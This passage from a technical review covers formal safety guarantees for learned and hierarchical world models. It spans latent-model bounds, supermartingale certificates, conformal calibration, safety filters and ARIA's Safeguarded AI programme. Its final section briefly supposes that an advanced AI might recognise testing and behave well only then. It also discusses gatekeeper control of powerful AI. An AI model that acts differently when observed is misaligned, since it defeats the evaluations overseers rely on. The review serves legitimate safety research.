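A second problem is that the estimate measures an upper bound on L rather than L itself, and more data would not fix this. For example, the robot on the six-cell grid moves east with probability 0.6 and otherwise stays where it is. A latent model with exactly these probabilities has L = 0, but the average of P̄ over the observed transitions is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, so the estimate is 0.48. A perfect model of a random environment can therefore have a large estimated loss. The estimate approaches zero only if the next latent state is almost always predictable.

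### When separately trained rooms are joined

WAE-DQN trains in each room separately and spreads the agent's starting positions evenly over the possible entry positions. In the joined system, the agent enters wherever the planner's route takes it, so it visits the states of a room in different proportions than in training. The average loss measured in training may therefore differ from the average loss in the joined system.

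Suppose the latent model of a room is exact except along one wall, where its error is 0.5, and the robot spends 1% of its training steps there. The training loss is 0.005, but if the planner's route keeps the robot by that wall half the time, the loss in operation is 0.25.

Cipollone and colleagues' RARL deals with this shift by assumption, whereas Delgrange and colleagues prove a reuse theorem. For the joined system,

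|true value − latent value| ≤ (L_I + K · L_rooms) / (ξ(1 − γ))

Here L_I is the error in a learned model of where the robot enters each room. The model was fit to 25,600 samples collected by running the policies in a random order. L_rooms is the average of the training losses, weighted by how often the robot uses each policy. The theorem requires that training cover every state that the robot keeps visiting in the joined system. If the planner leads the robot to a state outside that coverage, the training losses don't measure what happens there.

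#### The size of the constant

The constant K allows for the change in proportions. Its main factor, κ, is in the published formula

κ = r^(number of states)

where r is the largest ratio, in either direction, between the probability of an entry state in training and in operation. If no probability differs by more than 1%, r is 1.01. With 10,000 states, κ is then about 10⁴³. Even with only 8,192 states it would be about 10³⁵.

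The exponent comes from a general theorem that allows every transition probability in a Markov chain to change. Here only the entry distribution changes, and a direct calculation gives a far smaller constant. The expected number of visits to a tile during one crossing is a weighted average over the entry states. If no entry state becomes more than 1.01 times as likely, no tile gets more than 1.01 times as many expected visits per crossing. The average crossing can become shorter by a factor of at most 1.01. The share of time the robot spends on any tile therefore grows by a factor of at most 1.01² ≈ 1.02, which can replace 10⁴³ in the proof.

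The same calculation works for a bigger change. Suppose training uses 24 entry states equally often, the robot always enters in the same one of them after training, and a crossing takes between 30 and 50 steps. Visits per crossing can rise by a factor of 24 and crossings can shorten by a factor of 50/30, so κ is at most 40. The bound multiplies κ by the transition loss, which is usually much too large and is therefore the more serious obstacle.

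### What the grid and Doom experiments found

Delgrange and colleagues tested their method in a grid world with rooms of 20 × 20 cells and in a Doom map with eight rooms, both with adversaries that move between rooms. In the grid world, the agent loses a life when it touches an adversary or runs out of time. The researchers trained only four policies for each environment, one per direction, and used them in all the rooms.

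The estimated losses for the four directions ranged from 0.48 to 0.78 in the grid world and from 0.32 to 0.48 in Doom. With γ = 0.99, the bound on the value from the start exceeds 48 in the grid world and 32 in Doom, even for single-step episodes. For 100-step episodes, these numbers would be 100 times larger. Since values lie between 0 and 1, the bounds give no information about how accurate the predictions are.

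The predictions themselves can still be compared with what happened:

| Environment | Predicted discounted value | Observed discounted value | Observed success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, 9 rooms, 11 adversaries, 1 life | 0.14 | 0.075 | 0.55 |
| Grid, 9 rooms, 11 adversaries, 3 lives | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.70 |
| Grid, 25 rooms, 23 adversaries, 5 lives | 0.35 | 0.008 | 0.57 |
| Grid, 49 rooms, 47 adversaries, 7 lives | 0.004 | 0.000006 | 0.03 |
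| Doom, 8 rooms, 8 adversaries | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.89 |
| Doom, 8 rooms, 14 adversaries | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.78 |
| Doom, 8 rooms, 20 adversaries | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.39 |

The grid results are the same in the paper's first version (2024) and in the 2025 revision, which added Doom. Delgrange and colleagues describe the work as mainly theoretical. They consider the grid predictions consistent with the observations because each lies between the observed discounted value and the success rate. They also point out that Doom has lower losses and more accurate predictions than the grid, as expected from the theory.

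The first argument is weak because the discounted value and the success rate are so far apart in the grid world that a prediction can lie between them and still be wrong by a factor of 40. With nine rooms and three lives, the predicted value was 0.43, the observed value was 0.01, and the observed success rate was 0.70. Even an agent that always succeeds would have to arrive in about 83 steps to achieve the predicted value, while the observed value and success rate correspond to about 420 steps. Going from one life to three also tripled the predicted value, while the observed value fell by a factor of seven.

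Extra lives probably allow slow runs to succeed, since an agent that runs out of time loses only one life. The number of lives left on entering a room also depends on what happened in earlier rooms, and a distribution that depends only on the door averages over those differences. Either effect could contribute to the error, but the experiments do not separate them.

The Doom predictions are good and follow the decline as the number of adversaries rises. But because of the discount, even an exact value of 0.24 would guarantee a success rate of only 24%, while the agent succeeded 89% of the time.

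The method worked better for training agents. A single DQN agent, trained on the whole nine-room grid with three lives and a time limit five times as long, learned to touch adversaries less often but struggled to reach the goal. The four room policies still worked on a 25-room grid without retraining, but almost always failed on a 49-room grid.

### Certificates for each edge of a task graph

*Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2023) presents CLAPS, an algorithm that requires a known, continuous formula for the next state. The next state may depend on a random disturbance with a known distribution. The state space must be bounded, but the states can be continuous and the run can be infinitely long.

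To use CLAPS, an engineer writes the task in SPECTRL, a language that combines reach-avoid tasks with "then" and "or", as in "reach room 3 or room 4 without hitting a wall, then reach the charger". The task becomes a graph without cycles, whose vertices are regions of states and whose edges are reach-avoid tasks from one region to the next. CLAPS works forward through the graph and trains policies only for the edges it needs. With each policy, it learns a certificate called a reach-avoid supermartingale.

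#### How a supermartingale proves safety

The certificate is a function V that assigns a number to every state. For some λ > 1 and ε > 0, it has to meet four conditions:

- V is never negative.
- V is at most 1 in every starting state.
- V is at least λ in every unsafe state.
- Outside the target, wherever V is at most λ, its expected value after the next step is lower by at least ε.

V behaves like the money of a gambler whose every bet loses on average. A gambler who starts with 1 and can't go into debt has a probability of at most 1/λ of ever holding λ or more, so the robot reaches an unsafe state with probability at most 1/λ. V can't keep falling on average forever without going below zero, so the robot must eventually reach the target or a state where V is at least λ. This takes at most 1/ε steps on average. The robot therefore reaches the target safely with probability at least 1 −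 1/λ.

Suppose a robot in a corridor has a stairwell five tiles behind it and its goal five tiles ahead. Each step takes it one tile forward with probability 0.8 and one tile back with probability 0.2. Let V = 2^(−x), where x is the number of tiles it has advanced. V is 1 at the start and 2⁵ = 32 at the stairwell. The expected value after a step is

0.8 × V/2 + 0.2 × 2V = 0.8V

so V falls by 20% on average. Its lowest value before the goal is 1/16, so ε can be 0.0125. The certificate proves that the robot falls down the stairs with probability at most 1/32, or 3.1%.

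#### A tighter bound for long chains

The proof for a single edge covers every state in its starting region, so the bounds for successive edges multiply, as they do for contracts, and a small excess in each bound compounds. Žikelić and colleagues tighten the bound by requiring V to fall by a fixed percentage instead of a fixed amount. They prove that the two kinds of certificate are equivalent, so the change does not restrict which systems the method can handle.

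In the corridor, the robot needs at least five steps to reach the stairwell, and V shrinks by 20% on average in each step. The bound on the risk becomes 0.8⁵/32, or 1.0%. The exact risk is about 0.1%.

| | Risk in one corridor | Guaranteed success over 20 corridors |
|---|---|---|
| Original bound | 3.1% | 0.53 |
| Tighter bound | 1.0% | 0.81 |
| Exact calculation | 0.1% | 0.98 |

Žikelić and colleagues tested CLAPS in Stochastic Nine Rooms, an existing navigation environment to which they added random disturbances. They report that the algorithm solved complex tasks with formal guarantees, and that dividing the tasks into simpler ones was necessary.

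#### Why the systems stay small

A network trained to satisfy the four conditions on sampled states may still violate them elsewhere, so a checker has to cover the whole region, commonly with a grid. If V, the policy and the dynamics change at a bounded rate, a condition that holds at a grid point with enough margin also holds in the space around it.

The number of points in such a grid grows exponentially with the number of variables, a problem called state explosion. At 100 points per variable, two variables need 10,000 points, four need 100 million, and the ten variables of the FaSTrack drone would need 10²⁰. A 60 × 45 image has 2,700 pixels, and usually no formula describes how they change from one step to the next.

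A check can fail even when the policy is safe, because training did not find a suitable V or the grid was too coarse. More training or a finer grid might then make the check succeed. If the policy often crashes, no certificate with a high λ exists.

### Work since 2025

Later research has gone beyond single reach-avoid tasks. *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) deals with ω-regular properties, a large class that includes returning to the charger infinitely often. "Complete" usually means that a certificate exists whenever the property holds, though it may still be hard to find.

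*Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) connects certificates to the value functions used in reinforcement learning. Under a fixed policy, the exact probability of eventual failure already has nearly the form of a certificate, because its average over the next states equals its current value. A learned value function is only an approximation, so it still has to be checked.

*Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) does part of the checking while the system runs. The monitor examines only the states that occur, so it does not need a grid over all the others. But any problem then appears during the run, so the robot needs a safe way to stop. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) is also about learned certificates. For learned models, *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) draws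 on Delgrange's earlier papers and deals with changing environments.

### Choosing between the two

| | Learned latent model | Supermartingale certificate |
|---|---|---|
| What engineers must supply | A map and a simulator | A task, the dynamics and the distribution of disturbances |
| What the guarantee covers | Discounted value, averaged over starting states, with a stated confidence | Probability of success from every starting state |
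| Images as input | Yes | Not practical |
| Typical failure | The bound is larger than 1 | Nobody finds a certificate, or the check takes too long |

A certificate is the better choice for a system with a few continuous variables and well-understood motion, because its proof covers even the worst starting state. The latent model is useful for training and planning when a robot sees only images, but its PAC bound is not yet evidence of safety.

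A simpler statistical option for such a robot is to test complete runs. The same Hoeffding calculation that requires 14,979 single transitions to estimate the loss to within 0.01 also applies to them. If engineers run the finished system 14,979 times in the simulator, they can say with 95% confidence that its true success rate there is at most 0.01 below the observed rate. This error is not multiplied by a factor of 100 or 10,000. At 420 steps per run, the test takes about 6.3 million steps, which is feasible in many simulators. As with the earlier tests of complete runs, the result covers only one plan and one building.

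Measuring each crossing separately avoids this and also lets engineers combine the two methods. They could use a certificate for a room beside a stairwell, where the robot's motion depends on a few known variables, and a contract based on sampling for a room where the robot has to recognise people from images. Engineers can multiply the two success probabilities in the high-level model, provided that each holds from every state in which the robot may enter the room. The confidence level then applies only to the sampled rooms, as does the harder question of whether the engineers sampled the right entry states.

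## Hierarchical latent world models

Delgrange and colleagues learned a latent model of each room, but an engineer supplied the map that formed the level above. In a hierarchical latent world model, the upper levels are learned too. Each level predicts further ahead than the one below, so a planner can choose a rough route at the top and work out the details lower down. In 2026, models of this kind greatly improved performance on long tasks in which a robot sees only through a camera. A safety proof also requires a limit on their prediction error.

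### Predicting and planning at several time scales

As in Delgrange and colleagues' room models, an encoder produces the latent state and a predictor estimates the next one. Here, the latent state is a list of numbers. The planner encodes an image of the goal, tries many action sequences in the predictor and picks the one whose predicted final latent state is closest to the goal's. The robot carries out the first few actions, takes a new image and plans again.

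On long tasks, prediction errors accumulate and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially. Distance to the goal can also mislead the planner, since a robot arm often has to move away from the goal to pick something up.

*H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) addresses these problems by stacking several models. Each upper level takes every second latent state from the level below and re-encodes it in its own latent space, so one step at the third level covers four steps at the first. Another encoder summarises the actions between those states as one macro-action. The researchers train all the levels together on recorded images and actions, without rewards.

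With two levels, planning works as follows:

1. Encode the current image and the goal image at both levels.
2. At level 2, search for the macro-actions whose final predicted state is closest to the goal.
3. Take the first predicted state of that plan as the subgoal g.
4. At level 1, search for the actions that minimise ‖E₂(ẑ) − g‖², where ẑ is the latent state predicted at level 1 and E₂ is the level-2 encoder.
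5. Carry out some of these actions, take a new image and start again.

The earlier systems Director (2022) and THICK (2024) also learned hierarchical latent models from images, but they needed task-specific rewards. According to *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), Director's upper level gives goals to a trained policy, whereas THICK's lower level, like those of the 2026 systems, tries to match latent subgoals.

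### What the extra levels achieved

*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* presents HWM, in which both levels share one latent space. The upper level predicts each waypoint of a recorded run from the previous one. For a real robot arm, each macro-action is four numbers. The table compares HWM and H-JEPA with single-level planners. In Push-T, the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position, and in Visual AntMaze, a four-legged robot walks through a maze.

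| System and task | Single level | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|
| HWM, Push-T, goal 25 steps away | 84% | 89% |
| HWM, Push-T, goal 75 steps away | 17% | 61% |
| HWM, long routes in unfamiliar mazes | 44% | 83% |
| HWM, real arm picks up and places a cup | 0% | 70% |
| H-JEPA, Visual AntMaze, two levels | 18% | 39% |
| H-JEPA, Visual AntMaze, three levels | 18% | 73% |
| H-JEPA, Visual AntMaze, four levels | 18% | 63% |

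HWM needed up to three times less planning compute than the single-level planners, and the three-level H-JEPA also used less than its single-level counterpart.

The HWM experiments also support the earlier argument that long steps accumulate less error. To predict two seconds ahead on robot recordings, the lower level needs up to 16 steps and the upper level only one. The lower level was more accurate up to about one second ahead, and the upper level from about 1.5 seconds. These are average errors, so they do not show how bad the worst prediction is.

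Part of H-JEPA's gain comes from measuring distance to the goal in a more abstract latent space. When Zhang and colleagues changed only this measure and kept a single-level planner, the best success rates on AntMaze were between 22% and 31%, depending on the model. Reaching 73% also required subgoals. Extra levels can also hurt performance. The three-level H-JEPA did poorly on Push-T, probably because many recordings were too short to train it.

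### A planner that finds the model's errors

*Mind the Gap* (Caselli, Massafra et al., 2026) tested whether an extra level helps an already trained model. It froze LeWorldModel, the single-level model that H-JEPA builds on, and added an upper level like HWM's. The table shows success rates on Push-T.

| Planner | Goal 50 steps away | Goal 75 steps away |
|---|---|---|
| Single level | 52.7% | 18.0% |
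| Added level, unrestricted search | 38.7% | 15.3% |
| Added level, search near recorded macro-actions | 48.7% | 32.7% |
| The same, keeping to the first list of subgoals | 64.0% | 22.0% |

The added level at first made planning worse. The lower level succeeded 73.3% of the time at 50 steps when the researchers gave it subgoals from recorded runs, so it was not the main problem. They then compared two-step predictions with the recorded latent states. The errors for the first and second steps were 0.081 and 0.216 with the recorded macro-actions, and 0.347 and 0.011 with the planner's. The planner had found plans that seemed to end almost exactly at the goal, but their first subgoal, the one the robot acts on, was a poor target.

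The upper level is trained only on macro-actions that summarise real behaviour, but the planner can try any list of numbers, including ones that correspond to nothing the robot could do. Restricting the search to values near recorded macro-actions partly solved this problem. Keeping to the first list of subgoals helped at 50 steps but not at 75, where the robot needed to correct its plan along the way.

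A planner that picks the best-looking of many plans tends to pick one that the model rates too highly. Suppose a robot compares 1,000 routes, and the model is right about 999 of them but wrongly predicts that the robot can drive straight through a shelf on the last one. That route looks shortest, so the planner chooses it every time and the robot crashes. A more thorough search would make the planner more likely to find the bad route.

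*A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (2026) proves a general version of this point. The loss from planning with a wrong model depends on the largest gap between predicted and true cost among the plans the planner considers. This gap can be large even when the average prediction error, which training reduces, is small.

The gap is likely to be large near accidents, because there is little data about them. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), from Shanghai AI Laboratory, points out that safety-critical failures may never appear in a fixed training set. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, give an example in which the training data never showed a simulated car entering one of two forbidden regions. When a planned path entered that region, the model predicted that the car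 would suddenly reappear somewhere safe.

### Information missing from the latent state

Even perfect prediction of the latent state is not enough if that state omits something that matters for safety. Zhang and colleagues trained small networks to recover physical quantities from each level of H-JEPA. In AntMaze, the robot's position was easy to recover at every level, but the pose of its legs was harder to recover at higher levels. In another environment, the upper levels no longer encoded the position of a second object that sometimes jumped to a random place.

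This happens because a model can reduce its prediction error by dropping whatever it cannot predict that far ahead. Dropping such details often helps with planning, but it could be dangerous in a warehouse, where people and forklifts are among the hardest things to predict. An upper level might keep the robot's position but omit the forklift. The effect depends on the data, and in the simulated manipulation tasks, where everything changes at similar speeds, the upper levels lost little.

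A more extreme case occurred with DROID, a collection of real robot recordings in which the scene changes between recordings. When Zhang and colleagues trained only for prediction, the encoder kept the background, which is easy to predict, and discarded the robot. They fixed this by adding a training term that requires the action to be recoverable from two consecutive latent states.

Sometimes a robot's sensors do not supply the information its safety controller needs. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) had a robot hold a pan of wax over a hotplate. The controller was supposed to lift the pan before the wax got hotter than 72°C. With only a colour camera, it failed in 17 of 20 trials. With an infrared camera as well, it succeeded every time.

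This problem was less obvious from ordinary accuracy. A classifier using the colour camera's latent states labelled 87% of the images correctly, but its balanced accuracy, which gives safe and unsafe images equal weight, was only 63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Kim and colleagues also studied failures that are visible only once they happen. Their robot tilted an opaque bottle that could be empty or full of rice. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only model predicted a spill probability below 0.2 for more than half of the action sequences that caused a spill. With a touch sensor, the model did so for only one sequence. Using additional sensors only during training also made the robot safer when it operated with just a camera, although it became more cautious.

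### What a soundness proof would require

The conditions for a proof are the same as for other layered models, but they are harder to meet when the states are learned codes.

**Every encoder must preserve the safety condition.** As in any coarse model, a latent state has to count as unsafe if any situation it represents is dangerous, or if danger could arise during the steps that an upper level skips. If a model's latent states don't record the forklift, every latent state for "in the forklift lane" would have to count as unsafe, whether or not a forklift was there.

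A safety proof requires a set that contains every possible next latent state (an over-approximation), or at least one that contains the next state with a known probability. Predictors normally output a single next state or a probability distribution learned from data. At the upper levels, the set must also account for everything the lower-level planner might do on the way to its subgoal.

**A contract between levels.** Each subgoal that the upper level may choose has a contract. The contract's entry set is every detailed state that shares the current upper-level code, and its exit set is every state within a fixed distance ρ of the subgoal. The next contract must hold from every state in that exit set. HWM and H-JEPA choose actions that minimise the distance to the subgoal, but nothing guarantees that the remaining distance is small.

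A designer could add a classifier that predicts whether a subgoal is reachable. *Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) notes that such a classifier may be unreliable on the states that a planner generates if it was trained only on encodings of real images. The paper shows that the classifier is still correct on a predicted state if Lδ < γ. Here γ is the margin by which the classifier is correct on the true latent state, L is the most its output can change per unit of distance, and δ is the maximum distance between the predicted and true states. For example, if γ = 0.5 and L = 10, δ must be below 0.05. The condition again requires a worst-case limit on prediction error, and it assumes that the classifier is correct on the true state.

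A limited search of preprints since June 2025 found no soundness proof for a learned latent model with several levels, though earlier or differently described work may exist. Delgrange and colleagues' theorem covers two levels, but only the lower one is a learned latent model. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* proposes, as a goal for future research, learned models that support formal analysis.

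Guarantees for single-level systems are more developed. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) uses an MDP with interval probabilities to prove a statistical safety result for systems that use cameras. The result applies when the system operates in the environment that produced the training data. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) avoids latent inputs by computing each image directly from physical quantities, so it suits systems whose state an engineer can write down. Earlier tools replaced the camera with an image generator that takes a latent vector as input. Because this vector has no physical meaning, the analyst has to allow a wide range of values, which makes the set of possible images far too large.

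### Conformal bounds on prediction error

Conformal prediction replaces an error limit that always holds with one that holds with a chosen probability. The analyst runs the model on new data, sorts the errors by size and picks one as the limit. With 99 errors, the next error will be no larger than the 90th smallest with probability at least 0.9. This requires no assumption about the model, but the next error must be exchangeable with the earlier ones, which roughly means that it comes from the same conditions.

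In *Pixels to Proofs*, Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) build a planner on this idea for a single-level latent model. They calibrate an error set for each step and compute a tube around the planned path that allows for these errors. The planner keeps the whole tube inside the latent states that a classifier labels safe and inside the region the calibration data covers. They prove that the true latent states stay in the tube for all T steps with probability at least 1 − δ, provided the errors in operation are exchangeable with the calibration errors.

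The tube's guarantee covers latent states, so real safety still depends on the classifier. Nath and colleagues calibrate the classifier's threshold on images of violations, but the planner may reach states unlike those images. In one simulated task, a robot arm had to keep its gripper below 9 cm while moving a cube. It did so in 94% of runs, compared with at most 31% for the same planner without the tube. In a task with a rope and an obstacle, all the runs were safe. Each task had only 35 test conditions, and even 35 safe runs out of 35 would establish, with 99% confidence, only a success rate above about 88%.

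#### Long runs need many calibration errors

To cover T steps, the method allows each step a risk of δ/T, so a finite limit requires at least T/δ − 1 calibration errors. The robot takes 1,000 steps to cross twenty rooms, so a 0.99 guarantee requires at least 99,999 calibration errors.

An upper level that predicts one crossing at a time would need only 1,999 calibration errors for its 20 steps. But measuring each error takes a complete crossing of up to 50 steps, so the robot has to drive about as far, and the upper level would not save data. It would save computation and might keep the tube narrower.

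#### When the planner changes the conditions

A planner can easily break exchangeability. Suppose 90% of the movements in the calibration data are slow, with errors below 1 cm, and the rest are fast, with errors above 5 cm. The 90% limit is then about 1 cm, which covers all the slow movements and none of the fast ones. If the planner moves fast half the time, the limit covers only 50% of its movements.

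In *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, Mittal and Gupta (2026) measured this effect on 192 recorded transitions of a real robot arm. They changed how often they drew transitions with large movements, rather than running a planner. At the strongest shift, limits meant to cover 90% of cases covered only 55.0%.

They corrected the limits by weighting each calibration error by how much more often its situation occurs in operation than in calibration. If the robot moves fast five times as often in operation, errors from fast movements count five times as much. A classifier that learns to distinguish calibration data from operating data can estimate these weights before the outcomes are known. With estimated weights, coverage returned to 90.9%. The weighting reduced precision, because 500 weighted errors carried only about as much information as 73 unweighted ones.

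Weighting cannot help in situations that never occur in the calibration data, since there are no errors to weight. The unfamiliar macro-actions in *Mind the Gap* are an example, so a designer would have to restrict the planner's search before correcting the limits. Mittal and Gupta's guarantee also applies to only one step and holds only on average across situations, so it does not rule out frequent large errors beside a stairwell. A designer could instead widen the limits enough to cover any shift up to a chosen size, but *When Environments Shift* (2026) warns that this can make the controller too cautious.

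### Latent safety filters

A safety filter checks each action before the robot carries it out. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, build one for failures that are easy to see but hard to describe in equations, such as spilling sweets from an open bag. They train a classifier ℓ that is negative on latent states that show a failure. They then look for a function V that satisfies

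V(z) = min( ℓ(z), max over actions a of V(z′) )

where z′ is the next latent state that the model predicts. V(z) is the lowest value of ℓ that the robot will encounter if it acts as safely as possible. A negative V means that the model predicts a failure whatever the robot does. If an action would lead to a state with V below a small positive threshold, the filter replaces it with the safest action available.

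The original reachability theory gives a guarantee when the equations of motion are known and V is exact, but here both the model and V are learned. Nakamura and colleagues say that even an exact solution would give assurance only relative to the data used to train the model and the classifier.

They tested the filter on a simulated car for which they could also compute the exact answer. The learned controller avoided the obstacle from 240 of the 250 starting states where a perfect controller would. In a simulation where a robot arm lifts a block from between two others, the filter reduced the share of runs with a toppled block from 36% to 20%. This protection is useful, but the failure rates are still far from those in the earlier contracts. Nath and colleagues also tested a filter of this type, which failed in every run to keep the gripper below 9 cm.

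#### Detecting when the model is wrong

Seo and colleagues extended the filter to avoid states where the model is unreliable. They train several predictors and treat strong disagreement between them as a failure. They set the threshold for disagreement with conformal prediction, using only data like the training data. The guarantee therefore limits how often the filter rejects familiar situations, but not how often it misses a new danger.

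The predictors can also agree and all be wrong. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) simulated a car that suddenly moved 1.5 times as fast as in training because of a slippery patch. The predictors barely disagreed, and the filter reacted too late to prevent a collision. Their own filter compares each prediction with what the camera then shows. When the errors grow, it uses the lowest V across a wider set of latent states. It detected the change in speed and steered the car away in time.

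This method also has a theorem, but it limits only how often the prediction error is larger than the filter allows for. With the settings from one of Cao and Bansal's robot simulations, this happens in at most 47% of the steps in a 100-step run, with 95% confidence. The limit falls towards 30% for very long runs. Cao and Bansal state that their method gives no formal safety guarantee. They add that the filter itself can break exchangeability, because its recovery actions may be missing from the calibration data.

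An engineer could place a filter like this below a hierarchical planner. If the filter is correct, a bad subgoal wastes time but does not cause an accident. The safety argument would rest entirely on the filter, so the upper levels would not need a proof. They would still have to handle interruptions, because each override leaves the robot off its planned path. In Cao and Bansal's simulations, the filter left more tasks unfinished partly because the robot's ordinary policy had never learned to resume after an override.

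## Whether layered models could support safety cases for advanced AI

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aircraft and nuclear power plants already have to meet strict standards of this kind. Some researchers want similar assurance for AI systems that plan and act on their own, and they expect the proofs to use models at several levels of detail.

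### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, use the name "guaranteed safe AI" for approaches that combine three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, or a bound on the probability that it fails.

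For the robot crossing twenty rooms, these components are the MDP, the reach-avoid property and the model checker. Dalrymple and colleagues want to build the same kinds of components for much broader tasks, such as giving medical advice or screening orders for synthetic DNA.

Some researchers argue that testing alone cannot justify enough confidence in the safety of advanced AI. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before release, yet users bypassed its safeguards within a day. A more capable system might recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then. Tests also provide little evidence about behaviour over long periods, because conditions change and powerful AI would itself change them.

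### What the levels are for

Nobody could check a fully detailed model of everything an advanced AI might affect. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a more abstract model can be easier to verify but less accurate in its predictions. On their scale of world models from 0 to 5, level 4 models are "formally verified as sound abstractions of fundamental physical laws". Their definition of a sound abstraction resembles the simulation relations described earlier. They suggest stacking such models, as physics describes fluids in terms of molecules and molecules in terms of atoms, but concede that the computation would be immense.

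The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds work on this idea. Its call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), lists three relationships between models that a new modelling language could verify: exact simulation, "coarse-graining, sound abstraction (behavioural containment)", and approximation within a bounded distance. Earlier sections covered these as bisimulation, over-approximation and the ε of tracking controllers, respectively. The programme's original thesis, also titled *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), likewise calls for proofs that can use "abstractions and approximations that have certified error bounds".

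The plan also operates at more than one timescale. In *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, Kolly and Segerie describe an early version in which a high-level policy runs for perhaps a week and assigns tasks to narrow agents that each run for perhaps a minute. The narrow agents train in detailed simulations of small parts of the world, while the high-level policy learns only whether each task succeeded. These tasks are essentially options, and each would need a contract. The world model would add detail only where it matters, as lazy abstraction does. For example, a model of a robot in a room would include chemistry only if the robot was doing a chemistry experiment.

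The earlier bound on how model errors add up, which Dalrymple and colleagues also use, shows how accurate such a model has to be. Even if a policy always meets its specification in the model, a 0.99 guarantee over a week (10,080 minutes) requires an error of at most about one in a million per one-minute step. With one-hour steps, an error of one in 17,000 per step would be enough, but only if someone establishes the error over a whole hour directly.

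### How Safeguarded AI has changed

In his original thesis, Dalrymple proposed a "gatekeeper" that would let a powerful AI system act only within verified limits. Frontier AI models would help experts write the world model and would search for proofs. People would audit the world model, and a small trusted program would check the proofs. He wanted to demonstrate this in at least one narrow domain, such as balancing an electricity grid.

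ARIA has since dropped much of that plan. In November 2025 it cancelled the part of the programme that would have trained specialised AI systems. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview with Dalrymple, explains that general-purpose models were improving so fast that he expected many of the necessary skills to appear without special training. ARIA then dropped its planned second round of funding for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. By mid-2026, Nora Ammann had replaced Dalrymple as director, according to ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*.

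In *Safeguarded AI*, a new thesis from May 2026, Ammann reports that £18 million has moved from machine learning to tools for modelling and proof. She also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before. The programme has £59 million in total and ends in late 2027, and physical systems remain a later goal.

In mid-2026 the main tools were still being developed. The project featured on ARIA's page has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes and started working with industrial partners. This groundwork is useful, but it is far from a guarantee about an AI system in operation.

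Cybersecurity is probably an easier place to start, because the program code already provides most of the detailed model. Ammann points to an earlier US defence programme in which verified software, including the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, even on a crewed helicopter. However, Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware, which the code does not describe. Success in cybersecurity would show that AI can make proofs easier to produce, but not whether anyone can write a good enough model of a hospital or a city.

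### Where coarse-graining moves the burden of proof

Critics of Dalrymple's plan object that its world model would have far too many states and actions for existing model checkers. Kolly and Segerie mention COOL-MC, a tool that can prove properties of agents that play Atari games. Such tools build a Markov chain by querying the agent's neural network and then check the chain. With a much larger world, the analyst could stop when the computing budget runs out and miss some states, or merge states into a coarser model. Coarse-graining would still leave the analyst to prove that the merged states represent the original ones well enough.

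Defenders of the plan accept that coarse-graining is essential, that machine learning would have to find most of the coarse states, and that tighter bounds take more computation. But they reply that a bound can be sound even for a model with infinitely many states, for example if the coarse model uses intervals wide enough to contain every true probability.

Suppose a policy needs at least a 0.99 probability of staying safe. A badly chosen coarse model might show only that the probability is between 0.62 and 1, while a better one might narrow it to between 0.992 and 0.999. The first range is correct but too wide to show that the policy meets the requirement, so the policy stays switched off. Poor coarse-graining therefore makes the AI system less useful without making it more dangerous.

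This is a good answer to the objection about how the coarse model relates to the detailed one. It works even if an untrusted AI proposes the coarse states, provided that a trusted checker then proves the intervals. It does not meet the objection if the intervals come only from samples, as in R-AVI, because they can miss the worst case.

The answer does not show that useful bounds are practical to compute. The largest model in the benchmarks described earlier had 660 million states but only 14 different blocks, and the open world is much less repetitive. Defenders concede that current model checkers are unlikely to scale well. They hope that AI will find other kinds of proof, and they think the hard part is developing a framework for combining world models.

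A sound coarse model does not help if the detailed model is wrong about the world. Ammann writes that as proof search scales up, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". With less to check in the proofs, people would have more reason to check the assumptions behind them.

### Whether anyone can validate a model of the open world

Commenters on *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* doubt that a good enough world model is possible. One considers a very modest requirement, that a screen correctly show which program is running on a computer. An AI could violate it by exploiting an undiscovered software flaw, so the world model would have to include every such flaw or treat any action that might exploit one as dangerous. Another commenter, who works on quantum chemistry, reports that simulating a one-nanometre cube of material can take days on hundreds of processor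 cores. Persuasion is even harder to handle, because it is unclear how to state formally that an AI must not change people's minds in ways they would object to.

Better prediction would only partly help in making a safety case. Zou (2026), in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, gives the example of a model that has learned that collisions are more common in poor visibility. A safety argument must also cover what happens if visibility deteriorates during a journey or a sensor degrades. Learned world models often leave out the assumptions and operating limits that such an argument depends on.

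Dalrymple and colleagues have three replies:

- The world model can include its own uncertainty, which then weakens the guarantee by the right amount.
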